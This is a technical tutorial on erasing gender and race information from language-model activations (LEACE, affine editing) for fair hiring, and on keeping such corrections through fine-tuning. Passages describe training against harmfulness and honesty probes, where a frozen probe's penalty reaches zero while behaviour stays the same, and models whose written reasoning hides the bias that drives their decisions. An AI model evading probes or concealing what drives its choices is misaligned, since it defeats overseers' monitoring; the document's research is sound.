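Deleting a single probe's direction usually isn't enough, because a new probe can use what remains. In the two-entry example from earlier, deleting the best direction, (9, 1), still left a score that separated the groups with an AUC of 0.66. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeated the deletion until nothing useful was left. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

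1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
2. Delete the component of every activation along the classifier's weights. The results lie in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors on which its weights have no effect.
3. Train a new classifier on the results and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the more common group.

They tested this on word vectors for the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier separated the two sets perfectly before the edit and was 49.3% accurate after 35 rounds. Deleting ten directions learned from data cut accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten based on hand-picked pairs such as "he" and "she" cut it only to 80.7%. A small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds.

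Each round also deletes any other information in the direction, which can include features that only correlate with the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a model to detect the sentiment of tweets, using data in which 80% of the positive tweets were in African American English. The edit reduced the gap in detection rates between dialects from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

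In the two-entry example, a second round would delete the only remaining direction and leave nothing. Deleting the mean difference instead leaves h₁ − h₂, which contains no information about the group. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar advantage in real word vectors. A single projection along the difference between group means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and it disturbed other relationships between words less.

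### LEACE and its guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at predicting the attribute if and only if every group has the same average activation.

The proof assumes a convex loss, such as the logistic loss given earlier, which is the kind classifiers are usually trained to minimise. With such a loss, a linear classifier's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation were replaced by its group's average. If the group averages are equal, the replaced activations are all identical, so the classifier can do no better than give everyone the same score. Conversely, if the averages differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the logistic loss below that of the best constant guess.

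Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared distance they move. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average of all activations. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions in which the rescaled group means differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, the formula reduces to

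r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·(μ₁ − μ₀)] (μ₁ − μ₀)

where w is the covariance-adjusted direction. As described earlier, LEACE measures along w and subtracts along the mean difference.

In the two-entry example, w = (9, 1), μ₁ − μ₀ = (2, 2) and, for groups of equal size, μ = (0, 0). For the activation (1, 4), the fraction is 13/20 = 0.65, so LEACE subtracts (1.3, 1.3) and returns (−0.3, 2.7). Deleting the component along the mean difference would subtract (2.5, 2.5). LEACE removes less because the second entry is noisy, so a high value there is only weak evidence of group membership. The average squared distance moved across both groups is 3.8 for LEACE and 7 for deletion.

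Both edits leave the same information, so a classifier retrained afterwards would do equally well with either. The smaller edit matters when the network's later layers stay fixed and take the edited activations as input.

LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than nullspace projection. To erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations, Belrose and colleagues had to remove only 17 dimensions with LEACE, while twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left some of the information. When engineers edit several layers, each edit changes the activations at all later layers, so edits fitted separately to the original model may leave some of the attribute behind. Engineers can reduce this risk by fitting LEACE from the first layer to the last, running each layer on activations already edited at the previous one.

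### What remains after LEACE

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and, as noted earlier, only the data used to fit the edit. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured what this leaves, using the activations of four image models on photographs of faces. They erased visible attributes, such as high cheekbones, and tried to recover them:

| Probe trained after LEACE | AUC |
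|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, tested on new data | 0.54–0.55 |
| Small neural network, tested on new data | 0.86–0.90 |

The first result is true by construction, so an auditor cannot learn anything from it about new applicants. The last result shows that most of the information remained in a nonlinear form. A network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they might use that information, but this result does not show whether they would.

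Retraining a classifier on the edited activations can also undo much of the benefit. Using the biographies described earlier, Belrose and colleagues compared how often a profession classifier was correct for women and for men in each profession. LEACE reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the edited activations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, cancelling about two-thirds of the improvement.

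One possible reason is that gender can remain readable within a profession even when it is unreadable across the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues warned of this, giving nurses as an example. He and colleagues proved that this always happens when the attribute and the task are correlated and an edit equalises the group means while keeping a linear signal for the task.

Using LEACE to remove the influence of sex can create a difference between equally qualified men and women. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% of the men are. A "nurse" score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, regardless of sex, so women average 0.8 and men average 0.2. LEACE makes those two averages equal. If nurses still score 1 point more than non-nurses of the same sex, women must now score 0.6 points less than men in the same profession.

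He and colleagues found this effect in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE reduced the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. A version of LEACE that equalises the means only among patients with the same diagnosis kept the AUC at 0.865. After either edit, a nonlinear probe could detect the tube within each diagnosis about equally well, with an AUC of about 0.77. The new version's advantage depends on a strong correlation between the attribute and the label, and it helped little on average on the face photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly related.

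Hiring rules usually require that equally qualified applicants get the same treatment, so equalising the groups' mean representations within each level of qualification fits the requirement better than equalising them overall. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar by training each round's classifier on people from a single profession. Both approaches need enough labelled examples of each group at each level of qualification or in each profession.

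### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks point out that LEACE and its predecessors were mostly built for models that summarise a text in a single vector. Using them in a chatbot would require labels showing which of hundreds of tokens carry the attribute, and such labels are rarely available. Researchers have therefore mostly edited chatbots with simpler methods based on one direction, including ablation.

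Ablation sets the component along that direction to zero, which assumes that zero means "attribute absent". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this assumption is usually false, because typical activations can lie far from zero. Their alternative, affine concept editing, moves the component to a chosen reference value b:

h′ = h − (u·h − b)u

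Karvonen and Marks set b halfway between the two groups' average components. If the groups average 3 and 1, then b = 2. Activations with components of 2.8 and 1.1 both move to 2, changing by 0.8 and 0.9. Ablation would move both to 0, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the lower group's average if the components within each group have a standard deviation of 0.4.

Affine editing and ablation remove the same information, because each sets every activation's component along u to a single value. They differ only in whether the later layers often received that value during training. An engineer could also reasonably replace the midpoint with the average for texts with no marker, which may not lie exactly in the middle.

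Karvonen and Marks used a version without LEACE's guarantee. They divided each entry of the mean difference by that entry's standard deviation, which reduced the damage to some models, then edited along the resulting direction. In the two-entry example, where the standard deviations within groups are 1 and 3, this gives (2/1, 2/3), or (3, 1) after rescaling. Editing along (3, 1) leaves the score h₁ − 3h₂ unchanged, and that score still separates the groups with an AUC of 0.62. A refitted probe may well still detect the attribute, so the edit should be judged by whether decisions still depend on the attribute.

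### Editing race and gender at once

Karvonen and Marks corrected race and gender together by calculating each correction from the original activation and subtracting both:

h′ = h − (u_r·h − b_r)u_r − (u_g·h − b_g)u_g

This reaches both targets only if the race direction u_r and the gender direction u_g are perpendicular. Let c be their cosine similarity. Subtracting the gender correction also changes the race component, which ends up at

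u_r·h′ = b_r − c(u_g·h − b_g)

Suppose c = 0.2 and an activation is 1 unit above the target along both the race and gender directions. Each correction removes 1 unit along its own direction and another 0.2 along the other, so both components finish 0.2 below their targets. The corrections can also turn a difference in race into a difference in gender. If two activations differ only by 1 unit along the race direction, their edited versions differ by 0.2 units along the gender direction.

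Editing race first and gender second doesn't solve this, because the second edit disturbs the first. The exact solution is to calculate both corrections jointly:

h′ = h − U(UᵀU)⁻¹(Uᵀh − b)

where the columns of U are the two directions and b lists the two targets. In the example, this subtracts 0.833 units along each direction, and 0.833 + 0.2 × 0.833 = 1, as required. The joint formula costs almost nothing extra, so there is little reason to use the separate one. Correcting more attributes makes it more important, since each new direction can overlap with all the others.

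### Anti-bias instructions in realistic hiring

Karvonen and Marks tested whether a model's hiring decisions depend on race and gender, first with instructions alone and then with the edit. They used 111 real résumés from the information technology sector and changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They asked the model whether to interview each candidate, and measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates, in percentage points.

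Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions: a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, a stronger warning against favouring or disfavouring any group, a request to check for hidden assumptions, and a long statement of fair hiring principles. Three of the models were leading commercial ones in 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and four were open (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B).

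In a simple setting, as in earlier studies, the instructions seemed to work. Averaged over the four instructions, racial bias in the open models was below 2 points. Adding details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, raised bias to as much as 12 points, and to almost 15 for one model with one instruction. With the description of Meta, the three commercial models had a racial bias of 6 to 9 points.

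Whenever substantial bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but it was about as large after they deleted that language. A hiring rule against decisions based on race also forbids favouring Black candidates.

Small changes to the task had unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed most of the racial bias in the Meta setting, but the bias returned when the prompt also said to interview only about the top 10% of candidates.

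An auditor who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed the bias. A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender, even in settings where the outcomes were clearly biased. The researchers also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed, and again found no mention of race or gender. In one pair of otherwise identical résumés, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", describing her government experience as transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker" partly because his experience was in government and the military.

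Removing names wouldn't fully solve the problem. In another test, the researchers added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymised résumés. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by up to 7.6 points, averaged over the four instructions. A college also suggests other things, such as prestige, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

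### What the edit achieved

The edit requires access to activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the open models. They estimated the race and gender directions from a separate set of invented decision scenarios, then edited every token at every layer. Average bias fell below 2.5 points in all the realistic settings and was typically under 1 point. Bias also fell in the college test, even though the directions were estimated from other markers. This result is their best evidence that the models had been inferring race from the colleges.

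The table gives averages over the four instructions in the Meta setting. A positive gap favours Black candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

| Model | Racial gap in points | Interview rate | MMLU score | MMLU loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.92% → 79.82% | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.67% → 75.19% | 0.48 |
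| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.29% → 76.18% | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.19% → 69.48% | 3.71 |

The choice of target mattered for the Gemma-3 models. In early trials, setting the components to zero worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest this is because activations in Gemma-3 are unusually large.

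This is a much better result than Nguyen and Tan's race subspace achieved when they moved it to a new prompt format, but the averages hide some larger gaps. After the edit, the average gender gap for Gemma-3 12B in the Meta setting was only 0.7 points in favour of women. The gap was 5.4 points in favour of women with the third instruction and 3.2 points in favour of men with the fourth, and these largely cancelled out. Some of this variation is probably chance, since there were 222 pairs for each instruction. But an employer will use one prompt, and the averages alone can't rule out a bias of several points for that prompt.

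The edit also changed overall interview rates, not just the gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral, whose interview rate for Black candidates fell from about 46% to 33%, close to the rate for White candidates both before and after the edit. It doesn't fit Gemma-3 12B, which interviewed 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit and about 67% of each afterwards, so the rate rose even for the group it had favoured. The edit seems to have made that model more lenient in general, which would matter to an employer with a fixed number of interviews. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

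The study covers only two racial groups and two genders, not characteristics such as age or disability. One direction with a midpoint is a natural choice for two groups, but three or more groups generally need several directions and a common target. The prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use, and résumé screening is only one step in hiring.

### A recommender whose outputs diverged more

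In *Fair on the Surface?* (August 2026), Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues report the opposite result. They gave language models a user's favourite films or books and asked for ten recommendations, once with the sentence "The user is a woman" and once with "The user is a man". Then they deleted the gender direction, estimated as the mean difference between the two versions, and compared the lists again.

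Internal difference was 1 minus the cosine similarity of the activations for the two versions. Output difference was 1 minus the rank-biased overlap of the two lists, a score that gives more weight to agreement near the top. Both measures are 0 when the two versions are identical.

| Model and data | Internal difference | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 → 0.0019 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
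| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 → 0.0009 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

Removing gender information from the activations made the recommendations depend more on the stated gender in all three cases. Lu and colleagues also list results for three other conditions, but those are estimates that assume a similar effect, so they add no evidence.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Lu and colleagues set the gender component to zero, which broke the Gemma-3 models in the hiring study. They edited only five layers, and only while the model read the prompt. While writing the list, the model could still use gender information from the unedited layers. That could explain why the lists still differed, but it doesn't easily explain why they diverged more. Damage from setting the component to zero better explains the increase. A damaged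 model might respond erratically to small differences between prompts, and a change in the first title can affect all the titles after it.

The two studies also measured different things. Lu and colleagues counted any difference between a user's two lists, even those that favoured neither gender. Karvonen and Marks measured the net gap between groups, in which opposite changes cancel. If an edit made 8% of decisions flip in favour of White candidates and 8% in favour of Black candidates, the net gap would be zero, although about one decision in six would depend on the name. Some of the improvement in the hiring study could in principle hide erratic decisions of this kind.

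The recommender study also lacks a random-direction control, so almost any edit of this size might have caused the divergence. Its results are a strong reason not to judge an edit by the activations alone, but they remain weak evidence against affine editing until someone repeats the study with that control and with a midpoint target at every layer.

### Checks after an edit

An engineer who has edited a model to remove an attribute's influence should run these checks on texts that played no part in fitting the edit:

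- **Bias in new contexts.** Run counterfactual pairs with the exact instructions, company description and job advert that the employer will use. Include markers that were not used to estimate the direction, such as colleges. Report each prompt separately, and count the flips in each direction as well as the net gap.
- **A refitted linear probe.** Train it on the edited activations and test it on new texts, both overall and among applicants with similar qualifications.
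- **A refitted nonlinear probe.** Expect it to succeed after a linear edit. If it does, the attribute is still decodable, and patching between the members of a pair can show whether the model still uses it. Removing nonlinear information is a harder problem with its own costs.
- **Unaffected inputs.** Compare decisions before and after the edit on texts with no marker, and compare the overall acceptance rate for each group. Then test questions where the attribute should matter, such as whether an applicant in a hijab is entitled to an exception from a dress code. Repeat these tests with a random direction edited in the same way, as a control.

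## Making a correction last through further training

An edit that passes these checks works on one version of a model, but it can fail if the employer fine-tunes that version on its own records or the vendor releases a new one. How it fails depends on where the engineer applied it.

### Edits at run time and edits in the weights

A run-time edit is code that changes activations while the model runs. Training can't alter that code, but the edit keeps using the old direction. In the earlier example of two round clouds 4 standard deviations apart, a 30° turn barely lowered the frozen probe's AUC. But editing along the old direction after that turn leaves a gap of 4 × sin 30° = 2 standard deviations between the groups, so a refitted probe would have an AUC of 0.92. So a frozen probe's continued accuracy isn't evidence that an edit along the same direction still works.

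*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared run-time steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. The paper's tentative explanation is that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap.

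An engineer can instead write an ablation into the weights. Each layer adds its output to the activation through a matrix W, so replacing every such matrix with

W′ = W − uuᵀW

stops the layers from writing anything along u. The model then needs no extra code. Affine editing also adds a constant, which a matrix alone can't supply, so that part needs a separate bias term or has to stay at run time. The weakness of a weight edit is that later training can change the model around it.

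### How training rebuilds a dependence

Suppose a correction has brought a hiring model's weight on sex down to zero, and the employer fine-tunes the model on 200 past decisions about equally qualified applicants. The employer interviewed 60 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women. The model predicts

p = 1 / (1 + e^−cg)

where g is 1 for men and −1 for women, and c starts at 0, so everyone gets 50%. Training moves c in proportion to the average of (y − p)g, where y is 1 for an interview and 0 otherwise. That average is 0.1, so c rises. It stops at ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, where the model predicts 60% for men and 40% for women. The dependence comes back because it makes the predictions more accurate.

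The same thing can happen when nobody wrote the attribute into the labels. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, trained a model on financial advice from politically right-leaning Reddit posts. Its answers on unrelated political topics also moved to the right. They explain that training updates can't separate the part of the data that teaches the task from a part that merely accompanies it.

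Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found that correcting a model before fine-tuning hardly reduced bias in the resulting classifiers, while slight changes to how often words occurred together in the fine-tuning data affected it significantly. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *RobustDebias*, report that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social bias in BERT models. They change the training objective instead of the data, using a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which aims for good results on the part of the data where the model does worst rather than on average.

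### Relearned bias and corrections that transfer

The best-known evidence of relearning comes from *Debiasing isn't enough!*, in which Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) studied seven masked language models, which learn by filling in blanks in text. They corrected each for gender bias in three ways: projecting gender out of the activations, training on text with the gendered words swapped, and randomly switching off more of the network during training. All three reduced the models' preference for stereotyped sentences.

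They then fine-tuned the models on three tasks. Compared with uncorrected models given the same training, the corrected ones were generally less biased when judging whether two sentences had similar meanings, but more biased when predicting occupations and when judging whether one sentence implied another. In two of the models, which they tested every 500 steps, bias rose during training on every task, with or without a correction.

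Kaneko and colleagues trace the relearning to associations within the training texts and to biased labels. For example, labelling "A nurse is walking" as implying "A woman is walking" teaches a stereotype that neither sentence contains. They also note that corrections failed most often on the tasks whose texts had the largest excess of masculine words. But those two tasks also had the most training data (about 251,000 and 393,000 examples, against 5,700 for sentence similarity), so three tasks can't show which factor mattered. Part of the rise during training may come from the classifier on top of the model, which starts untrained and has to learn the task before it can apply a stereotype consistently.

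Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, seem to report the opposite. Their method, BiasUnlearn, trains LoRA weights to make stereotyped sentences less likely and their anti-stereotyped versions more likely, while keeping predictions on unrelated text close to the original. They trained these weights on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, then loaded them into the instruction-tuned versions. The table shows how often each instruction-tuned model preferred the stereotyped sentence, where 50% is ideal.

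| Instruction-tuned model | No correction | Weights from the base model | Weights trained on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.2% | 53.6% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 50.8% | 48.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned descendants of an unbiased base model will also be essentially unbiased. Their experiment can't show this, because it never trains a corrected model any further. The designs differ in two ways that matter:

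| | Kaneko and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Correct the model, then fine-tune it | Fine-tune the model, then add the correction |
| Measure after the last step | Bias in the answers to a task | Preference for stereotyped sentences |

The results don't conflict, because one correction can work on two versions of a model and still lose its effect when either is trained again. Across 28 models, Kaneko and colleagues also found only weak correlations between sentence preferences and bias in the tasks. *Bias after Prompting* suggests that such mismatches between measures explain some of the contradictions in older work on whether bias carries over.

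*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the correction transferred. Yahia and colleagues measured bias in more than 780 saved versions of language models. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, bias rose mostly within the first 7% of pre-training, as the model learned which words occur together, and then changed little through instruction tuning. A base model and its chat version therefore share most of the bias that BiasUnlearn targets. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective corrections belong in pre-training, while Baksi and colleagues favour fine-tuning. The second view is more relevant for a hiring tool, because the tool's final training data consists of decisions about people, while general instruction data mostly does not.

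### Edits that stay in the weights but stop working

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, directly tested whether weight edits last through further training. An earlier version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, appeared at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, once to stop them refusing harmful requests and once to shorten their answers. They then trained each edited model in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and by reinforcement learning with a separate model scoring the answers.

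| | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Answer length in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

On average across the five models, supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the refusal edit's effect, although only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals. The same training barely changed the refusal rate of unedited models, so a general rise in refusals doesn't explain the reversal. The length edit mostly survived on average, but two of the five models lost most of it. The two training methods used different data, so the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer.

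In the models that refused again, training had restored only about 1% of what the edit removed from the weights, so an auditor who inspected the weights would have found the correction almost intact. Glass and colleagues infer that the models learned another way to refuse. They suspect that repeating the edit along the old direction would no longer work, though they didn't test this.

Fine-tuning can also undo edits to single facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) changed models' answers to factual questions, such as what an actress's mother tongue is, and then fine-tuned the models on other material. In GPT-J, up to 25.27% of the successful edits stopped working. Other models lost more of their edits. In Llama 2, the success rate for one set of 1,000 edits fell from 93% to 50% after LoRA fine-tuning and to 24% after full fine-tuning.

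Freezing the edited layers during further training doesn't help preserve the edits. In another test on Llama 2, edit success fell from 100% to 91% when Cheng and colleagues trained all the layers, but to 60% when they trained only the layers without edits. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each.

Neither study edited a protected attribute. Developers had also deliberately trained these models to refuse, which may make refusal unusually easy to revive. But Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Recoverable* that concepts erased from image generators can also return after ordinary fine-tuning. Anyone who corrects a hiring model should expect that further training could undo the correction, until a test on that model suggests otherwise.

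### Ablating the concept during fine-tuning

One remedy is to hide the attribute while the model learns its new task. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, do this in three steps:

1. Find the directions that carry the unwanted concept. They used sparse autoencoder features, or the main directions in which a trial fine-tune had changed the activations, and read example texts to decide what each direction meant.
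2. Fine-tune the model with those directions ablated from its activations.
3. Switch the ablation off and use the model normally.

During step 2, moving an activation along an ablated direction u does not affect the later layers, so it does not affect the loss. Training therefore provides no signal that would make the network depend on u, and the network has to learn to do the task without it.

In one of their tests, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, but in all the training examples the right pronoun also matched a pattern linking gender to profession. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model this pattern, so it failed on test sentences that reversed it. Ablation raised accuracy on reversed examples from near 0% to near 100% in some cases across this task and similar ones.

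The method doesn't remove a dependence that the model had before fine-tuning, and that dependence can return once the ablation is turned off. The model can also encode the concept outside the ablated directions, and kh4dien and colleagues note that the model may learn some other unwanted pattern instead.

Ablation also hides the concept where the task legitimately needs it, such as religion in questions about dress codes. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore leave the activations alone and restrict the weight updates. They fine-tune once without restrictions and find the strongest pattern in each layer's weight change, described by an output direction u and an input direction v. They then start again from the original model and replace each gradient G with

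G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

so that training can't strengthen that pattern, while anything the model already had along it remains. On the Reddit data, this more than halved the political drift and improved the financial advice. But the method assumes that the unwanted factor dominates the weight change. In hiring records where sex has a modest effect on decisions, the strongest pattern could well be the task itself, and blocking it would stop the model from learning the job.

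### Penalising a probe and refitting it

A different remedy adds a probe's score to the training loss. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes for harmful and dishonest answers. For a single linear probe with score z(h) = w·h + b, where a positive score means the unwanted property, the procedure is:

1. Fit the probe on labelled answers.
2. Let the current model write new answers and score the activation of every token.
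3. Update the model to reduce the average of max(0, 1 + z(h)), plus a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on harmless text.
4. Train the probe a little further on the updated model's activations, and return to step 2.

Without step 4, training can bring the penalty to zero without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose harmful answers score 3 on the probe and harmless ones score −3. If training lowers every score by 4, they become −1 and −7, and the penalty is zero. The gap between them is still 6, and later layers can adjust to the shift, so the model may behave as before. Refitting the probe would move its threshold to the new midpoint, −4, and harmful answers would score 3 again. In the harmfulness experiments with frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

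Refitting made the training work. The honesty score of Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several, without loss of general ability. New probes could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly afterwards (an AUC of 0.98–0.99), so the model had become more honest but still represented the difference between honesty and dishonesty. This is evidence against the common worry that training against a probe makes it useless for auditing. The harmfulness results were less clear, because the models almost never refused outright and often answered a harmful request with broken text or as if it meant something harmless.

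Using this method for race takes more than swapping the probe, because the study's probes detected a fault in the model's answers, whereas a race probe detects a fact about the applicant. Penalising what a race probe detects pushes the model to stop representing race, which is erasure, and decisions could still depend on whatever the probe misses. The closer equivalent would be to penalise the difference between the model's scores for the two members of a counterfactual pair.

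### Repeating the correction after every update

The simplest remedy is to expect the correction to fail and redo it:

1. Run the stored counterfactual pairs through the updated model with the old correction in place, and count the flips.
2. Collect new activations, with any run-time edit switched off, and estimate the direction and the target value again.
3. Replace the old run-time edit with the new one. For a weight edit, go back to an uncorrected copy of the updated model if there is one, and correct that.
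4. Repeat the checks from the previous section, and keep the old version in service until the new one passes.

Starting from an uncorrected copy avoids stacking one edit on another. If the vendor supplies a new version, that version is the uncorrected copy. If the employer fine-tunes the model itself, it can train the uncorrected model and apply the correction last, the order that worked for BiasUnlearn. Glass and colleagues also prefer run-time edits when the operator can access activations, because a direction is easy to recompute.

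This is the best default for most employers. It needs labelled pairs and some computing time but no change to the training, and the employer doesn't have to predict how the correction will fail. The other remedies are worth adding when the employer knows its training data reflects biased decisions.

### When to retest

An employer may not regard a short fine-tune as a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act, yet 1,024 training steps were enough to undo most of the refusal edit. A safer schedule ties each test to a technical event:

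| Trigger | Test |
|---|---|
| Someone chooses new training data | Compare past outcomes for equally qualified members of each group, and look for examples that contradict the correction, even if they are rare. |
| A fine-tuning run is under way | Run the counterfactual pairs every 500 steps. |
| A fine-tuning run ends, or the vendor releases a new version | Run the pairs, refit the probes, repeat the causal tests, and redo the correction. |
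| The vendor quantizes the model | Run the pairs and the frozen probe. Do the full set if either result has changed. |
| The prompt, job advert or résumé format changes | Run the pairs with the new text. |
| Nothing has changed, as far as the employer knows | Run the pairs once a year, or monthly if the vendor hosts the model and could change it without notice. |

Quantization barely affected Duan's probes, but it is on the list because Glass and colleagues cite evidence that it can restore knowledge developers had removed from a model.

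Each test should report results for each attribute separately. Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in the random seed used for training. On one benchmark, the overall bias score varied by 4 points across the models, while the score for physical appearance varied by 19. Scores for small categories are noisy, but an average can also hide a real change in one of them.

Testing both versions on the same pairs makes changes easier to detect. Suppose 3 of 300 pairs flip only in the old version and 12 flip only in the new one. If the update made no difference, each of those 15 pairs would be equally likely to flip in either version, and the chance of 12 or more flipping only in the new one would be 1.8%. That is enough evidence to hold back the new version and correct it again.

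## Measuring what a correction costs in capability

If an employer corrects its hiring model after every update, each correction may make the model choose applicants less accurately, get worse at reading and reasoning in general, or lose knowledge related to the attribute, such as the rules on religious dress. People also have to spend time labelling texts and checking results each time. These four drawbacks need separate measurements, because a correction can do well on three of them and badly on the fourth.

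### Four costs and one control

| Cost | What to measure before and after | What the control adds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | Share of right decisions, for each group separately | How much accuracy any edit of this size would cost |
| General ability | Unrelated tests such as MMLU, and the fluency of free text | Whether the edit damages the model more than a meaningless one does |
| Related knowledge | Questions where the attribute should matter, asked in several formats | Whether the loss comes from removing this attribute |
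| Labour | Hours spent on labelling, testing and review | How much review time goes on changes that any edit would cause |

The control is an edit of the same size along a direction unrelated to the attribute. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found such a direction by dividing their training examples into two groups at random and taking the difference between the groups' mean activations. This direction is a better control than one made of random numbers because it lies mostly along directions in which activations naturally vary. The engineer should repeat the test with several random divisions.

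Suppose a model makes the right decision for 80% of applicants before the edit, 77% after it, and 79.5% on average after the control edits. The control edits help explain the 3-point drop. About 0.5 points come from disturbing the activations at all, which a gentler edit might avoid. The other 2.5 points come from the information the direction carries.

Small losses may also be due to chance. If an edit turns 40 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right on a test of 1,000 questions, the score falls by one percentage point. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time.

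To estimate the labour a correction creates, reviewers can compare answers from before and after an edit without knowing whether it was the real edit or the control. If they flag 30 answers per 1,000 after the real edit and 25 after the control, most of their follow-up work has little to do with the attribute.

### The floor under equal outcomes

Some rules have a cost in accuracy that no method can avoid. Demographic parity requires two groups to receive positive decisions at equal rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom a positive decision is right. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any model satisfying demographic parity has

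Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

where Err is the share of wrong decisions in each group and p is the group's base rate.

If a share p of a group is qualified and the model selects a share q, at least |p − q| of the group must get the wrong decision. If the model selects the same share q from two groups whose qualified shares are p₀ and p₁, their error rates sum to at least |p₀ − q| + |p₁ − q|, which can't be smaller than |p₀ − p₁|.

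Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified in the first and 30 in the second. If it interviews 40 from each, it must reject at least 10 qualified people in the first group and interview at least 10 unqualified people in the second. If it interviews 50 from each, it can avoid errors in the first group but makes at least 20 in the second. Whenever it interviews the same number from each group, the two error rates sum to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

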